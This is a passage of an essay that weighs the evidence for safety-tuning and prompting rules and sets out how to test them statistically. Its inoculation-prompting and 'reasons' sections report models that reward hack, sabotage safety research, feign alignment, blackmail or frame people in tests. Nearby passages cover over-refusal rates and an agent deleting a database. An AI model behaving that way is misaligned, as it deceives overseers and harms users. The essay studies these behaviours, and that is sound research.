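Here a is the share of harmful requests that the model handles safely, and b is the share of harmless requests that it doesn't refuse. A model that refuses everything has an a of 100% and a b of 0%, so its combined score is 0, whereas the ordinary average would be 50%. Reporting both rates is still better, because a children's app and a medical reference tool need different balances.

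Safety scores can also rise without any improvement in safety tuning. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of models and found that many safety benchmarks correlate highly with general ability and training compute. If a company releases a larger model with a better safety score, its new safety method may not have contributed to the improvement. An ablation on a single model largely avoids this problem. Researchers also often test defenses only against weak attacks, and more advanced attacks can overcome many defenses, as Henderson, Qi and colleagues (2024) warned in *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning*.

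### A small share of safety examples

*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) tested mixing safety examples into fine-tuning data. The researchers trained LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B on 20,000 general examples plus 100 to 2,000 safety examples, most of which showed a refusal. Without the safety examples, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe answers to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions in one test. Adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples, about 2 to 5% of the mixture, made its answers much less harmful and barely changed its scores on three general benchmarks.

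The model trained with 2,000 safety examples responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill weeds. These questions were chosen to be tricky, so the rate on ordinary requests would probably be much lower. Training on harmful questions ("How do I...?") gave less protection against harmful commands ("Write a guide to...") than training on commands did.

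Bianchi's team started from models without safety training. Many developers now start from a chat model that already has some, so they need to preserve safe behavior more than create it.

Later tests support the rule that refusals need harmless examples to balance them. The best-documented case is *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026). After training only on harmful prompts, a model with 8 billion weights refused 32–36% of plain harmless requests. Adding an equal number of harmless examples cut this to 14–17%. Unsafe answers on one test rose from 2–3% to 5–8%, which many developers would accept for so many fewer needless refusals.

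The Manacá team added many more refusals to its training data while keeping the amount of general data fixed. The general share fell from about 49% to 10.6%, and needless refusals nearly doubled. In a later comparison of mixtures, 30 to 50% general data worked best. With 40%, the model handled 93.8% of harmful requests safely and refused 8.8% of harmless ones. Those figures appear to be 15 of 16 requests and 3 of 34, so the test was too small to show which share in that range is best.

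There doesn't seem to be one right share of safety examples. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) settled on 1,200 safety examples and 1,200 examples against needless refusal, far from the few percent in Bianchi's mixture. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) found that adding safety examples produced smaller and smaller safety gains while increasing needless refusals. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025), raising the general data from 4,000 to 20,000 examples while keeping safety examples at 4,000 preserved more of the models' general abilities but made them less safe.

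The content of safety examples may matter as much as their number. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared training examples that contained a refusal, the reasons for refusing, or both. When the examples contained only reasons, models refused fewer harmless requests than with either of the other two versions, and this held from 256 to 2,048 examples.

Safety examples also have limited coverage. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, found that adding them almost eliminated unsafe answers to harmful requests in a similar style, but the rate of unsafe answers stayed high for a style the examples didn't cover.

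The rule has spread partly through citation. *LSSF* (2026), which proposes a way to restore safety after fine-tuning, found that varying the share of safe data made no significant difference to its repaired models. It still calls such data "necessary" and cites Bianchi's experiment as evidence.

### Does any fine-tuning wear away safety training?

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, reported that training on popular, harmless datasets made GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 Chat answer more harmful requests. The effect was smaller than with deliberately harmful data, but it meant a developer could weaken a model's safety training by accident.

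In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) also found that fine-tuning two small open models on general datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, increased harmful answers in every case, although the amount varied. In the most extreme case, changing only the random seed raised the share of harmful requests that a model fulfilled from 73% to 82%. Safety declined much less when the team trained a model on its own answers to the same questions. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from new content or a new style of answer rather than from the fine-tuning process itself.

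In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the loss of safety to poor training settings. With one set of ordinary settings, Llama 2 7B Chat failed to refuse 16.0% of 520 harmful requests after training on Dolly. Adjusting the learning rate, batch size and related settings lowered the rate to 4.6% and slightly raised the model's score for following instructions. Mixing in Bianchi's safety data without adjusting the settings worked about as well, with a rate of 4.8%. Larger batches and gradient accumulation also helped preserve safety, although the evidence that they improve accuracy is poor.

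Some of this improvement may come from the models being more cautious overall. The share of harmless prompts that the Llama model answered acceptably fell from 80.5% to 74.8%, and it also fell for the Qwen and Phi models. The percentages fit a test of 210 prompts, so each drop was only 11 to 18 prompts. On a harder set of harmful requests, the better settings reduced the Llama model's unsafe answers only from 57.5% to 48.9%.

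Kim's team did better by keeping a running average of the weights during training, which limits how far they move from the original model. Unsafe answers on the 520 requests fell to 2.5%, and the share of acceptable answers to harmless prompts stayed at 80.0%. The data also mattered, since training on 15,000 examples from a third dataset, ORCA, produced no unsafe answers.

More recent results are less reassuring. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), full fine-tuning on just 100 harmless Alpaca examples raised unsafe answers from 0% to 85.7% in a Llama 3 model with light safety training, and from 0% to 59.6% in one with much more. Other abilities declined far less. Safety training can thus be fragile, but these results don't refute Kim's explanation, since gentler training settings might have prevented some of the increase in unsafe answers.

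However, gentle settings may limit how well a model learns its task. *DataRx* (2026) found that higher learning rates generally improved task performance but weakened safety training. A developer who chooses a learning rate by accuracy alone may therefore pick one that does more damage to safety. The search should include a safety test and a test for needless refusals.

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) selected settings by accuracy in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. They trained four open models with LoRA and gave them 1,840 harmful requests. The table shows how many answers the judge model, Llama Guard, marked as harmful.

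| Model | Before fine-tuning | After school mathematics | After multiple-choice science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.4% | 11.2% | 10.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 6.9% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 27.0% | 8.5% | 48.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.8% | 7.0% | 35.8% |

After training on mathematics, three models became slightly less safe by this measure, and Qwen3 4B became much safer. The Qwen models' poor safety scores after training on multiple-choice science are mostly a measurement error. These models had learned to reply with a single letter and often did so in response to harmful requests. Llama Guard marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. A model that has lost ability can therefore appear less safe, which is the reverse of the problem in *Safetywashing*.

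The conclusion can also depend on the benchmark. After training on mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B was safer than the original model on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another. Fine-tuning often weakens safety training, but the rule that any fine-tuning does so is wrong.

### A safety prompt in training and in use

Developers often add a safety prompt, such as an instruction to be helpful while avoiding harmful content. The usual advice is to fine-tune a model with the same prompt it will have in use, because models tend to do best when the prompts match. Lyu's team tested this by training Llama 2 7B Chat on school mathematics problems, with three training runs per version, and measuring the share of unsafe answers to 400 harmful requests.

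| Safety prompt in training | Safety prompt in use | Unsafe answers | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned | No | 2.8% | 20.3% |
| Not fine-tuned | Yes | 0.0% | 6.5% |
| No | No | 11.0% | 33.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 18.1% | 33.5% |
| Yes | No | 6.8% | 31.6% |
| No | Yes | 1.1% | 30.0% |

Including the safety prompt during both fine-tuning and use gave the worst safety result, even worse than never including it. Adding the prompt only during use almost eliminated unsafe answers but lowered the mathematics score by about 3.5 points. Lyu and colleagues found a similar pattern with Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and with medical and general training data.

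A likely explanation is that fine-tuning on mathematics teaches a model to comply with whatever follows the training prompt. If that prompt includes the safety instructions, the model learns to comply in their presence too, but if they are added only after fine-tuning, the model still associates them with caution.

The mathematics score doesn't show how often a safety prompt causes needless refusals. The result for Gemma 3 1B suggests that a long prompt can cause many, so developers who follow this advice should also test the model on harmless requests. Lyu's experiment used models from 2023, and newer ones may respond differently.

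### Inoculation prompting

Training data sometimes teaches a model unwanted behavior along with useful behavior. In inoculation prompting, developers train the model on examples that include an instruction to produce the unwanted behavior, then leave that instruction out when people use the model. Two teams published tests of this technique in October 2025, both under the title *Inoculation Prompting*.

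The method plausibly works because the instruction makes the unwanted trait likely before training begins. Suppose a developer wants a model to write in capital letters, but all the example answers are in capitalized Spanish. Without an instruction, the model might initially give the opening Spanish word a probability of 1%. The loss on that word would be −ln(0.01), or about 4.6, so training would push the model strongly toward Spanish. With the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the probability might already be 95% and the loss only 0.05, so training would do little to change the model's general habits.

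Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) ran this experiment on GPT-4.1. After training with the Spanish instruction, the model answered new requests in English, often in capital letters, though it learned to use capitals less well than it did without the instruction. With Qwen2.5-7B, the instruction did not interfere with learning to use capitals.

Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow fault makes a model misbehave much more widely. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may start to express hostility toward people. In tests on three datasets, adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced the wider misbehavior. The models still learned the narrow fault, so the method did not make their code secure.

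Two experiments suggest that the meaning of the prompt matters, not just its presence. In one, a prompt that described subtle errors in the code worked, while a very similar placebo prompt that didn't mention errors did not. In the other, Tan and colleagues first taught Qwen to associate the name Bob with Spanish. A prompt that relied on this kind of association worked as an inoculation only after the model had learned it.

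The second paper, *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers and colleagues, 2025), tested a way to choose the instruction. Prompts that drew out more of the unwanted behavior before training generally gave better protection afterwards, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four settings. Exceptions included three prompts that produced a lot of sycophancy but gave little protection against it. Anthropic warns in its summary that the correlation may be too noisy for choosing a prompt in advance, and that longer training weakened the effect in some cases.

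Anthropic also tested inoculation prompting in reinforcement learning, on models that had learned to reward hack, or get the reward by cheating instead of doing the task. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), these models also sabotaged safety research and pretended to be aligned. Changing one line of the training prompt to present the cheating as acceptable cut this wider misalignment by 75 to 90%, even though the models still cheated more than 99% of the time. Strict prompts against cheating increased this misalignment, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. Anthropic already uses inoculation prompting to train Claude, according to a blog post about the research.

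Studies support the basic effect of inoculation prompting but show that prompts can often still elicit the behavior. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts could bring the behavior back if they put the model into an internal state similar to its state during training. The experiments covered only Qwen2.5 models and two behaviors. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found the same weakness in a variant of the method. The model's misalignment score was 0.21 with an ordinary prompt and 0.38 to 0.51 with prompts related to those used in training.

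Inoculation also requires a model that shows the unwanted behavior when prompted to. In *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), the prompts often failed to produce that behavior before training, perhaps because the original model refused harmful requests. The paper proposes adding a small set of trained weights instead of a prompt. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes using the inoculation prompt only on examples that contain the unwanted behavior and giving the clean examples a variety of other prompts. This is meant to preserve wanted traits and reduce the number of prompts that bring back the unwanted one.

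### Good examples or good reasons?

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) distinguishes between teaching a model clear rules and cultivating its judgment. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, tests the related question of whether examples of good behavior work better when they include the reasons for it. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 and then placed it in fictional situations where it could pursue a goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime.

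Before the training, the model misbehaved 22% of the time. Training on about 10,000 examples of good behavior in very similar situations reduced this rate only to 15%. When the answers in the examples also discussed ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%, and nearly three times as much of this data reduced it to about 1%. The researchers got similar results when they trained each version on the same number of examples, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference.

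Training on a dataset one twenty-eighth the size, in which users ask for advice about their own ethical dilemmas, achieved the same 1%. This is stronger evidence of a general improvement because the training data looked much less like the test. The model also did better on a broader assessment of misaligned behavior.

However, the experiment didn't isolate the effect of giving reasons as cleanly as its title suggests. To produce the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution. Without this step, the misalignment rate was 19%, even though the answers still gave advice about ethical problems. The quality of the answers therefore mattered a lot, and giving reasons may be only part of what makes an answer good.

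Similarly, a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program found that models kept to their intended values more reliably in new situations if they read explanations of those values before training on examples, according to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better*. *Refuse without Refusal* found that reasons caused fewer needless refusals, which is consistent with that result but concerns a different problem.

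A low rate in such tests doesn't guarantee safe behavior elsewhere. Anthropic later assessed cybersecurity incidents and acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no sign of misalignment as severe as it then found.

### Verdicts on safety-tuning rules

Most of the evidence on the first three rules in the table comes from open models with 1 to 13 billion weights, far smaller than the leading commercial models. The evidence on inoculation and reasons includes larger models, but much of it comes from Anthropic, which has a stake in the results.

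| Rule | Main models tested | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Add a small share of safety examples | Open models, 1 to 13 billion weights | Conditional: reduces unsafe answers, but needs enough harmless examples to limit needless refusals; no single share suits every model |
| Expect any fine-tuning to wear away safety training | Open models, 1 to 8 billion weights, and GPT-3.5 Turbo | Conditional: common, especially with high learning rates, but not inevitable |
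| Use the same safety prompt in training and in use | Llama 2, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo | Unsupported on these models, where adding the prompt only in use was safer; untested on newer ones |
| Use inoculation prompting | GPT-4.1, Claude and small open models | Conditional: works if the prompt produces the unwanted behavior before training, but similar prompts can bring that behavior back |
| Teach reasons along with good behavior | Mainly Claude Sonnet 4 | Conditional: large gains in Anthropic's tests, which depended heavily on the quality of the answers |

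## What evidence should a rule have before people rely on it?

People should ask for more evidence for a rule when a mistake would do more harm. Adding "please" to a private chat wastes one word if it doesn't help, but a company that adds a useless inoculation prompt to its training data may release a model with a fault it believed it had removed. The table lists proposed standards for four uses.

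| Use | Evidence to ask for | When to test again |
|---|---|---|
| A personal habit that costs nothing | None, as long as nobody presents it as a fact | Try leaving it out after switching models |
| A default in a product | A paired test on several hundred of the product's own tasks, with the model it uses, plus a check for harm to cost, format and other tasks | At every model change |
| A published claim | A plan fixed in advance, an equally tuned baseline, a placebo, several wordings, several models and an interval; a replication by another team before anyone calls the rule supported | With each new generation of models |
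| A safety measure | Everything a published claim needs, plus attacks designed to defeat the measure, a test for needless refusals, and a test by people with no stake in the result | At every change to the model, prompt or training data, and during use |

Using a safety measure is different from relying on it. A company can sensibly add an untested safety instruction as a precaution if it keeps its other safeguards. It relies on the instruction once it drops another safeguard or releases a model it would otherwise have held back.

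Safety tests also need many items because the failures that matter may be rare. If a model gets 300 harmful requests and answers none unsafely, its true failure rate could still be about 1%. The upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of requests, so ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 requests without a failure. Even then, the result covers only requests like those in the test, and attackers will try others.

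### State the claim and fix the plan

"This skill helps" can refer to several comparisons. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026), a review of how researchers evaluate tools and skills for AI agents, describes an experiment by Cho and Park in which two comparisons gave opposite results. Agents did better on tasks where they retrieved a skill than on tasks where they didn't, apparently because they retrieved skills mostly on easier tasks. But on the tasks where they retrieved a skill, they did worse than the same agents with skills switched off.

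A testable claim names the tasks, the exact change, the models and the measure of success. Zhang also recommends deciding in advance how to treat awkward cases, such as an agent that never opens the skill or runs out of time. This follows a guideline for clinical trials, where researchers have to do the same for patients who stop taking the drug.

The claim should include the smallest effect that matters. This number depends on what the change costs, so statistics can't determine it. One extra point of accuracy might justify a short sentence in a prompt, but not a skill that doubles the running cost.

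Next, the tester writes down how many items to use, which measure decides the result and what would count as success. Without this plan, the tester can easily find a gain by accident. If a prompt has no effect and the tester runs five independent tests at the 5% level, at least one will show a significant difference, for better or worse, about 23% of the time. Looking at the results five times during a test and stopping as soon as they become significant raises the false alarm rate from 5% to about 14%.

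Advance registration means publishing the plan, with a date, before collecting the data. İşcan (2026) did this for *Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?* by committing every hypothesis and threshold to a public code repository. For a private test, a dated note that colleagues can see gives most of the same benefit. Researchers can still pursue ideas that come up later if they label them as exploratory, as Joshi and colleagues did with their distractor control.

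### Make the comparison fair

A tester who tries ten versions of the new prompt should also try ten of the old one, then compare the two winners on fresh questions. Computation should be matched too. Zhang cites a study by Hajimiri and colleagues in which the gains from augmenting a web-browsing agent could disappear when the plain agent had 15 steps instead of 10. The plain agent also received a trimmed version of each page, so the extra steps may not explain the whole effect. Someone who only wants to know whether to switch a feature on can count the extra computation as part of the feature, but someone looking for the best use of a fixed amount of computation should give both versions the same amount.

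The test should also include a placebo, a prompt with the same length and general form as the new one but without the ingredient that supposedly works. For example, asking a model for sources may also make its answers longer, which leaves more room for citations. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) therefore compared a request for at least two academic citations with a request that asked for an answer of similar length but didn't mention sources.

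İşcan's experiment shows how much a placebo can change the conclusion. It tested a prompt that told a coding model to follow the philosopher Karl Popper by treating each program as a conjecture and trying to refute it. Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, a very small model, had eight attempts at each of 164 programming problems, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt passed. The model solved 34.8% of the problems without the added prompt and 56.7% with it. But it also solved 54.3% with the placebo, a prompt of the same length containing ordinary programming advice, and 56.7% with a prompt containing only the Popperian headings. The full prompt beat the placebo by four problems, which could easily be chance. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from having any structured prompt at all.

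İşcan also found a reason to score by running the code rather than using a judge model. The judge's scores were very consistent, but it gave 10 of 20 points for substance to an answer that contained only the Popperian labels.

A test of skills can use irrelevant skills as the placebo. In *SkillCenter*, Sha, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 about 2,000 small programming and data tasks. The model solved 87% without skills, 83% with skills found by keyword search, and 84% with irrelevant skills of equal length. Most of the drop probably came from the extra text, whatever it contained.

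İşcan (2026), in *Form, Not Content?*, requires a technique to beat the untouched baseline first and then a placebo. A gain over the baseline alone may come from the form of the prompt, and because a placebo can do harm, a technique that beats only the placebo may just do less damage. The experiment tested whether small code models repair failed programs better when given information about their errors. They solved 10 of 40 hard tasks with that information and 12 with a placebo of the same form. İşcan points out that this doesn't prove the two are equally good.

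A placebo usually adds little compute. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) recommends random text of equal length as a standard control in studies of worked examples, and puts the added compute at one pass through the model per question.

Finally, a rule needs to be tested with several wordings and on more than one model. The tester can write five versions of the new sentence in advance and average their results.

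### How many items does the test need?

The approximate number of items for a paired comparison is

n = 7.84 × d / e²

Here d is the share of items on which exactly one of the versions is right, and e is the smallest effect that matters. This gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size at the 5% level. The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% chance. The formula is the simplest case of one in Miller's paper, with one answer per item, marked either right or wrong.

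The number of items needed depends on d because only disagreements can change the difference between the two scores. Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many items.

| Share of items on which the versions disagree | Items to detect 5 points | Items to detect 2 points | Items to detect 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 310 | 1,960 | 7,840 |
| 20% | 630 | 3,920 | 15,700 |
| 30% | 940 | 5,880 | 23,500 |

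A pilot of about 100 items gives a rough estimate of d. In the teacher's geography quiz, the prompts disagreed on 22 of 200 questions, so d was 0.11. Reliably detecting the two-point gain the teacher saw would take about 2,200 questions. With 50 questions and a d of 0.2, the test could reliably detect only effects of about 18 points or more.

Asking each question several times helps when new questions are hard to get. In an example of Miller's, a test with 198 questions can detect a difference of 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten. Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to remove the noise, unless the aim is to study the model at that temperature. Doing so makes the scores steadier, but they no longer reflect how the model behaves in use. A model that would be right 60% of the time on a question may then be right every time, and one that would be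 right 40% of the time may never be.

### A worked case

Suppose a company wants to add "Check every detail before answering" to the prompt of a customer-support product. The sentence makes replies slower, so the team decides in advance to keep it only if it raises accuracy by at least five percentage points. A pilot suggests that the prompts with and without the sentence give different results on about 20% of requests, so the team collects 630 past requests with known correct answers.

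On 70 requests, only the new prompt gives the right answer, and on 60, only the old one does. The other 500 have the same result with both. The difference is 10 / 630, or 1.6 percentage points. The share of disagreements is 130 / 630, or 0.206, so the standard error is

√((0.206 − 0.016²) / 630) = 0.018

or 1.8 points. The 95% interval runs from −2.0 to 5.1 points. It includes zero, so the test hasn't shown a gain. If the sentence had no effect, 130 disagreements would split at least this unevenly about 43% of the time.

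The team can also run an equivalence test, which checks whether the difference is smaller than a limit fixed in advance, here five points in either direction. The test has two parts, each at the 5% level. One checks whether a gain of five points or more can be ruled out, and the other does the same for a loss. Both succeed if the 90% interval lies entirely within the limits. This interval runs from −1.4 to 4.6, so the team can conclude that any effect is under five points and leave the sentence out.

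The 95% interval extends slightly beyond five points because it allows only a 2.5% chance of error on each side, which is stricter than the equivalence test requires. The result also depends heavily on the five-point limit. If the team had cared about a two-point gain, the same data would have been inconclusive, since a gain of four points is still plausible. If the team had chosen five points only after seeing that the interval ended at 4.6, the test would have provided little evidence.

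Showing that an effect is negligible can take slightly more items than detecting a real one. If the sentence had no effect, 630 items would give about a 75% chance of passing this equivalence test, and about 690 would give an 80% chance.

### Test again when the model changes

Most of the work in a test goes into collecting good items and checking the scoring. A team that keeps the items and scoring method can rerun the old and new prompts whenever it changes models. An equivalence test is particularly useful when deleting old instructions, because the team needs to know that it hasn't lost anything important.

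Some instructions need retesting more than others. In *小実験で試す、1〜2年前に作りこんだプロンプト最適化* (2026), an article about trimming old prompts, the Japanese developer Maruoka cites Anthropic's distinction between skills that make up for a model's weaknesses and those that describe a team's own procedures and standards. "Check the arithmetic twice" makes up for a weakness, so it may become unnecessary when a better model arrives. The team will still need "Write dates with the day first", because a model can't know the team's preference unless somebody supplies it.

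The test items can go out of date too. Vaugrante and colleagues recommend using harder questions as models improve. They also recommend recording the model version and test date, because companies may update a model without explaining what changed.

### How other proposals compare

Vaugrante and colleagues give recommendations on benchmarks, transparency, model updates and grading answers. Their grading advice is especially practical because it comes from their own failures. Their pattern-matching rules were often too vague, word-overlap scoring marked correct answers wrong when they were longer than the reference, and the task affected how a judge model graded the answer. They ask for enough tasks without saying how many, and they don't include a placebo. The standard benchmarks they call for would make published studies easier to compare but would be less suitable for a company testing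 its own product.

Miller gives formulas for calculating how many questions a test needs to detect a given difference in scores. In one worked example, detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions. But the formulas assume that the questions are a random sample of the ones that matter. They also can't be used to tell whether one prompt was tuned more than the other, or whether it changed two things at once.

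Marin, an open project that trains language models, announces its experiments in advance. Doing so makes it harder to change the goal afterwards or leave a failed run unreported, which is especially useful for expensive training experiments that few others can repeat. But an announced experiment can still have a weak baseline.

*PEDAL* (Kahveci, 2026) describes a platform for education researchers that gives every version of a prompt a DOI, a permanent identifier like those journals give to papers. Readers can then find the exact words that somebody tested, which many studies of prompting don't make easy. PEDAL's evidence about quality is weaker. A judge model scores the outputs, and the platform marks the best-scoring version as preferred, which favors versions that scored well by chance. The platform compares versions with the Mann-Whitney test, which treats the scores as two unrelated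 groups even though they come from the same items.

Maruoka's method is the easiest for a working developer to copy. Maruoka starts with a 244-character prompt for drawing a park with a swing and a bench, and adds instructions until an older-style model produces acceptable pictures, by which point the prompt has 3,665 characters. A newer model, GPT-6.2 Sol, then draws the scene from versions of the prompt with parts deleted, and a judge that can't see the prompt scores each picture. For the final check, the model draws three new pictures from the shortest promising version and three from the full prompt. The shorter prompt wins if all three of its pictures pass and its average score is at least as high as the full prompt's.

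Checking on new pictures is good practice, but three are too few. A prompt that produces a bad picture one time in five would still produce three good ones about half the time. And if both prompts were equally good, the shorter one would still get the lower average, and so fail, nearly half the time by chance. Three pictures are enough evidence for someone drawing a park, but a product's default prompt needs more.

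Jarmak's grades classify evidence that already exists, so they fit well with standards for how much evidence to ask for.

### Do tests cost more than they are worth?

A harmless personal habit, such as typing "please", usually needs little evidence, and testing it on 630 questions isn't worth the effort. The same kind of habit can be expensive in a product. A 20-word sentence in a prompt used for a million requests a day adds 20 million words a day for the model to process. Added text can also reduce accuracy, as it did in the tests by Sha and colleagues.

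Tests of coding agents cost much more than tests of short answers. Khatri capped spending at six dollars per run of Claude Code. At that cap, running 200 tasks three times each, with and without a context file, could cost up to $7,200. A small team could reasonably skip the test, keep its context file short and treat the benefit as unknown. The cost is a good reason for individuals and small teams not to test everything, but it doesn't justify presenting an untested habit as a finding.

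AI agents that run experiments might reduce the work of testing a rule, since models can already do much of the routine part. In Maruoka's experiment, separate calls to GPT-6.2 Sol drew the pictures, scored them and proposed the next change. But running the model often takes less work than preparing the test. The 630-item test needs only 1,260 answers from the model, but somebody has to find 630 realistic requests and make sure that the reference answers are right.

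Automation can also inflate scores, as it did in the prompt loops that Hu and Tang studied. An agent that can try hundreds of prompts overnight has many more chances to find one that scores well by chance. Neither experiment was designed to measure whether agents save money on a whole test. Cheaper runs are achievable, but showing that agents make trustworthy results cheaper would require a fair comparison in which people and agents test the same rules, count all the costs and check their conclusions against a much larger test.

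### Do benchmarks miss real use?

The choice of tasks can decide the result of a test. On ordinary programming tasks, none of the four models that Sha and colleagues tested improved meaningfully with retrieved skills. The researchers then wrote 18 tasks that asked for specific details from research papers, such as the dose of a chemical, which the models couldn't have guessed. Every model scored 0% without the right skill and between 61% and 78% with it. Someone who tested only the ordinary tasks would have concluded that skills are useless.

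This is a reason to use better test items. A company can test on a random sample of its own requests, with personal information removed, and score whatever its customers care about. The objection still applies to effects that appear only over weeks of use, such as whether people come to trust a product too much. Testing those effects requires a trial with real users.

### Do results expire too quickly?

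A published result about one model may be out of date before most people read it. An untested rule can go out of date just as quickly, and people who never test it won't notice. The best solution is a reusable test, which people can rerun on new models with little extra work. The problem is most serious for research that takes months to publish and years to replicate. Readers should treat such results as evidence about the models tested, and as a reason to check newer ones.

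### Do experts know things they can't yet prove?

Experience is a good guide to what to test first, and it sometimes leads experts to the right answer. Researchers found chain-of-thought prompting by trying out prompts, and the common belief that a new training method needs a new learning rate has held up well. But experts also recommended applying LoRA only to attention matrices and using gradient accumulation on a single device, and both did badly in fair tests.

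The amount of testing a rule needs also depends on the size of the effect. If an expert is right that a prompt transforms the results, a very small test will confirm it. If the new prompt succeeds on six items where the old one fails, and the reverse never happens, that result would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. Similarly, 18 tasks were plenty to show the value of the right skill. An effect that takes thousands of items to confirm is small, and people are unlikely to notice it reliably in daily work.

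Rare and serious failures are an exception. An engineer who has seen an agent delete a company's database knows about a risk that a test with 630 ordinary tasks would probably miss, and shouldn't wait for an ablation before acting. But a warning in the prompt may be the wrong remedy. As Jarmak points out, it doesn't remove the agent's ability to do the damage, so restricting the agent's access and keeping the backups where it can't reach them is safer.
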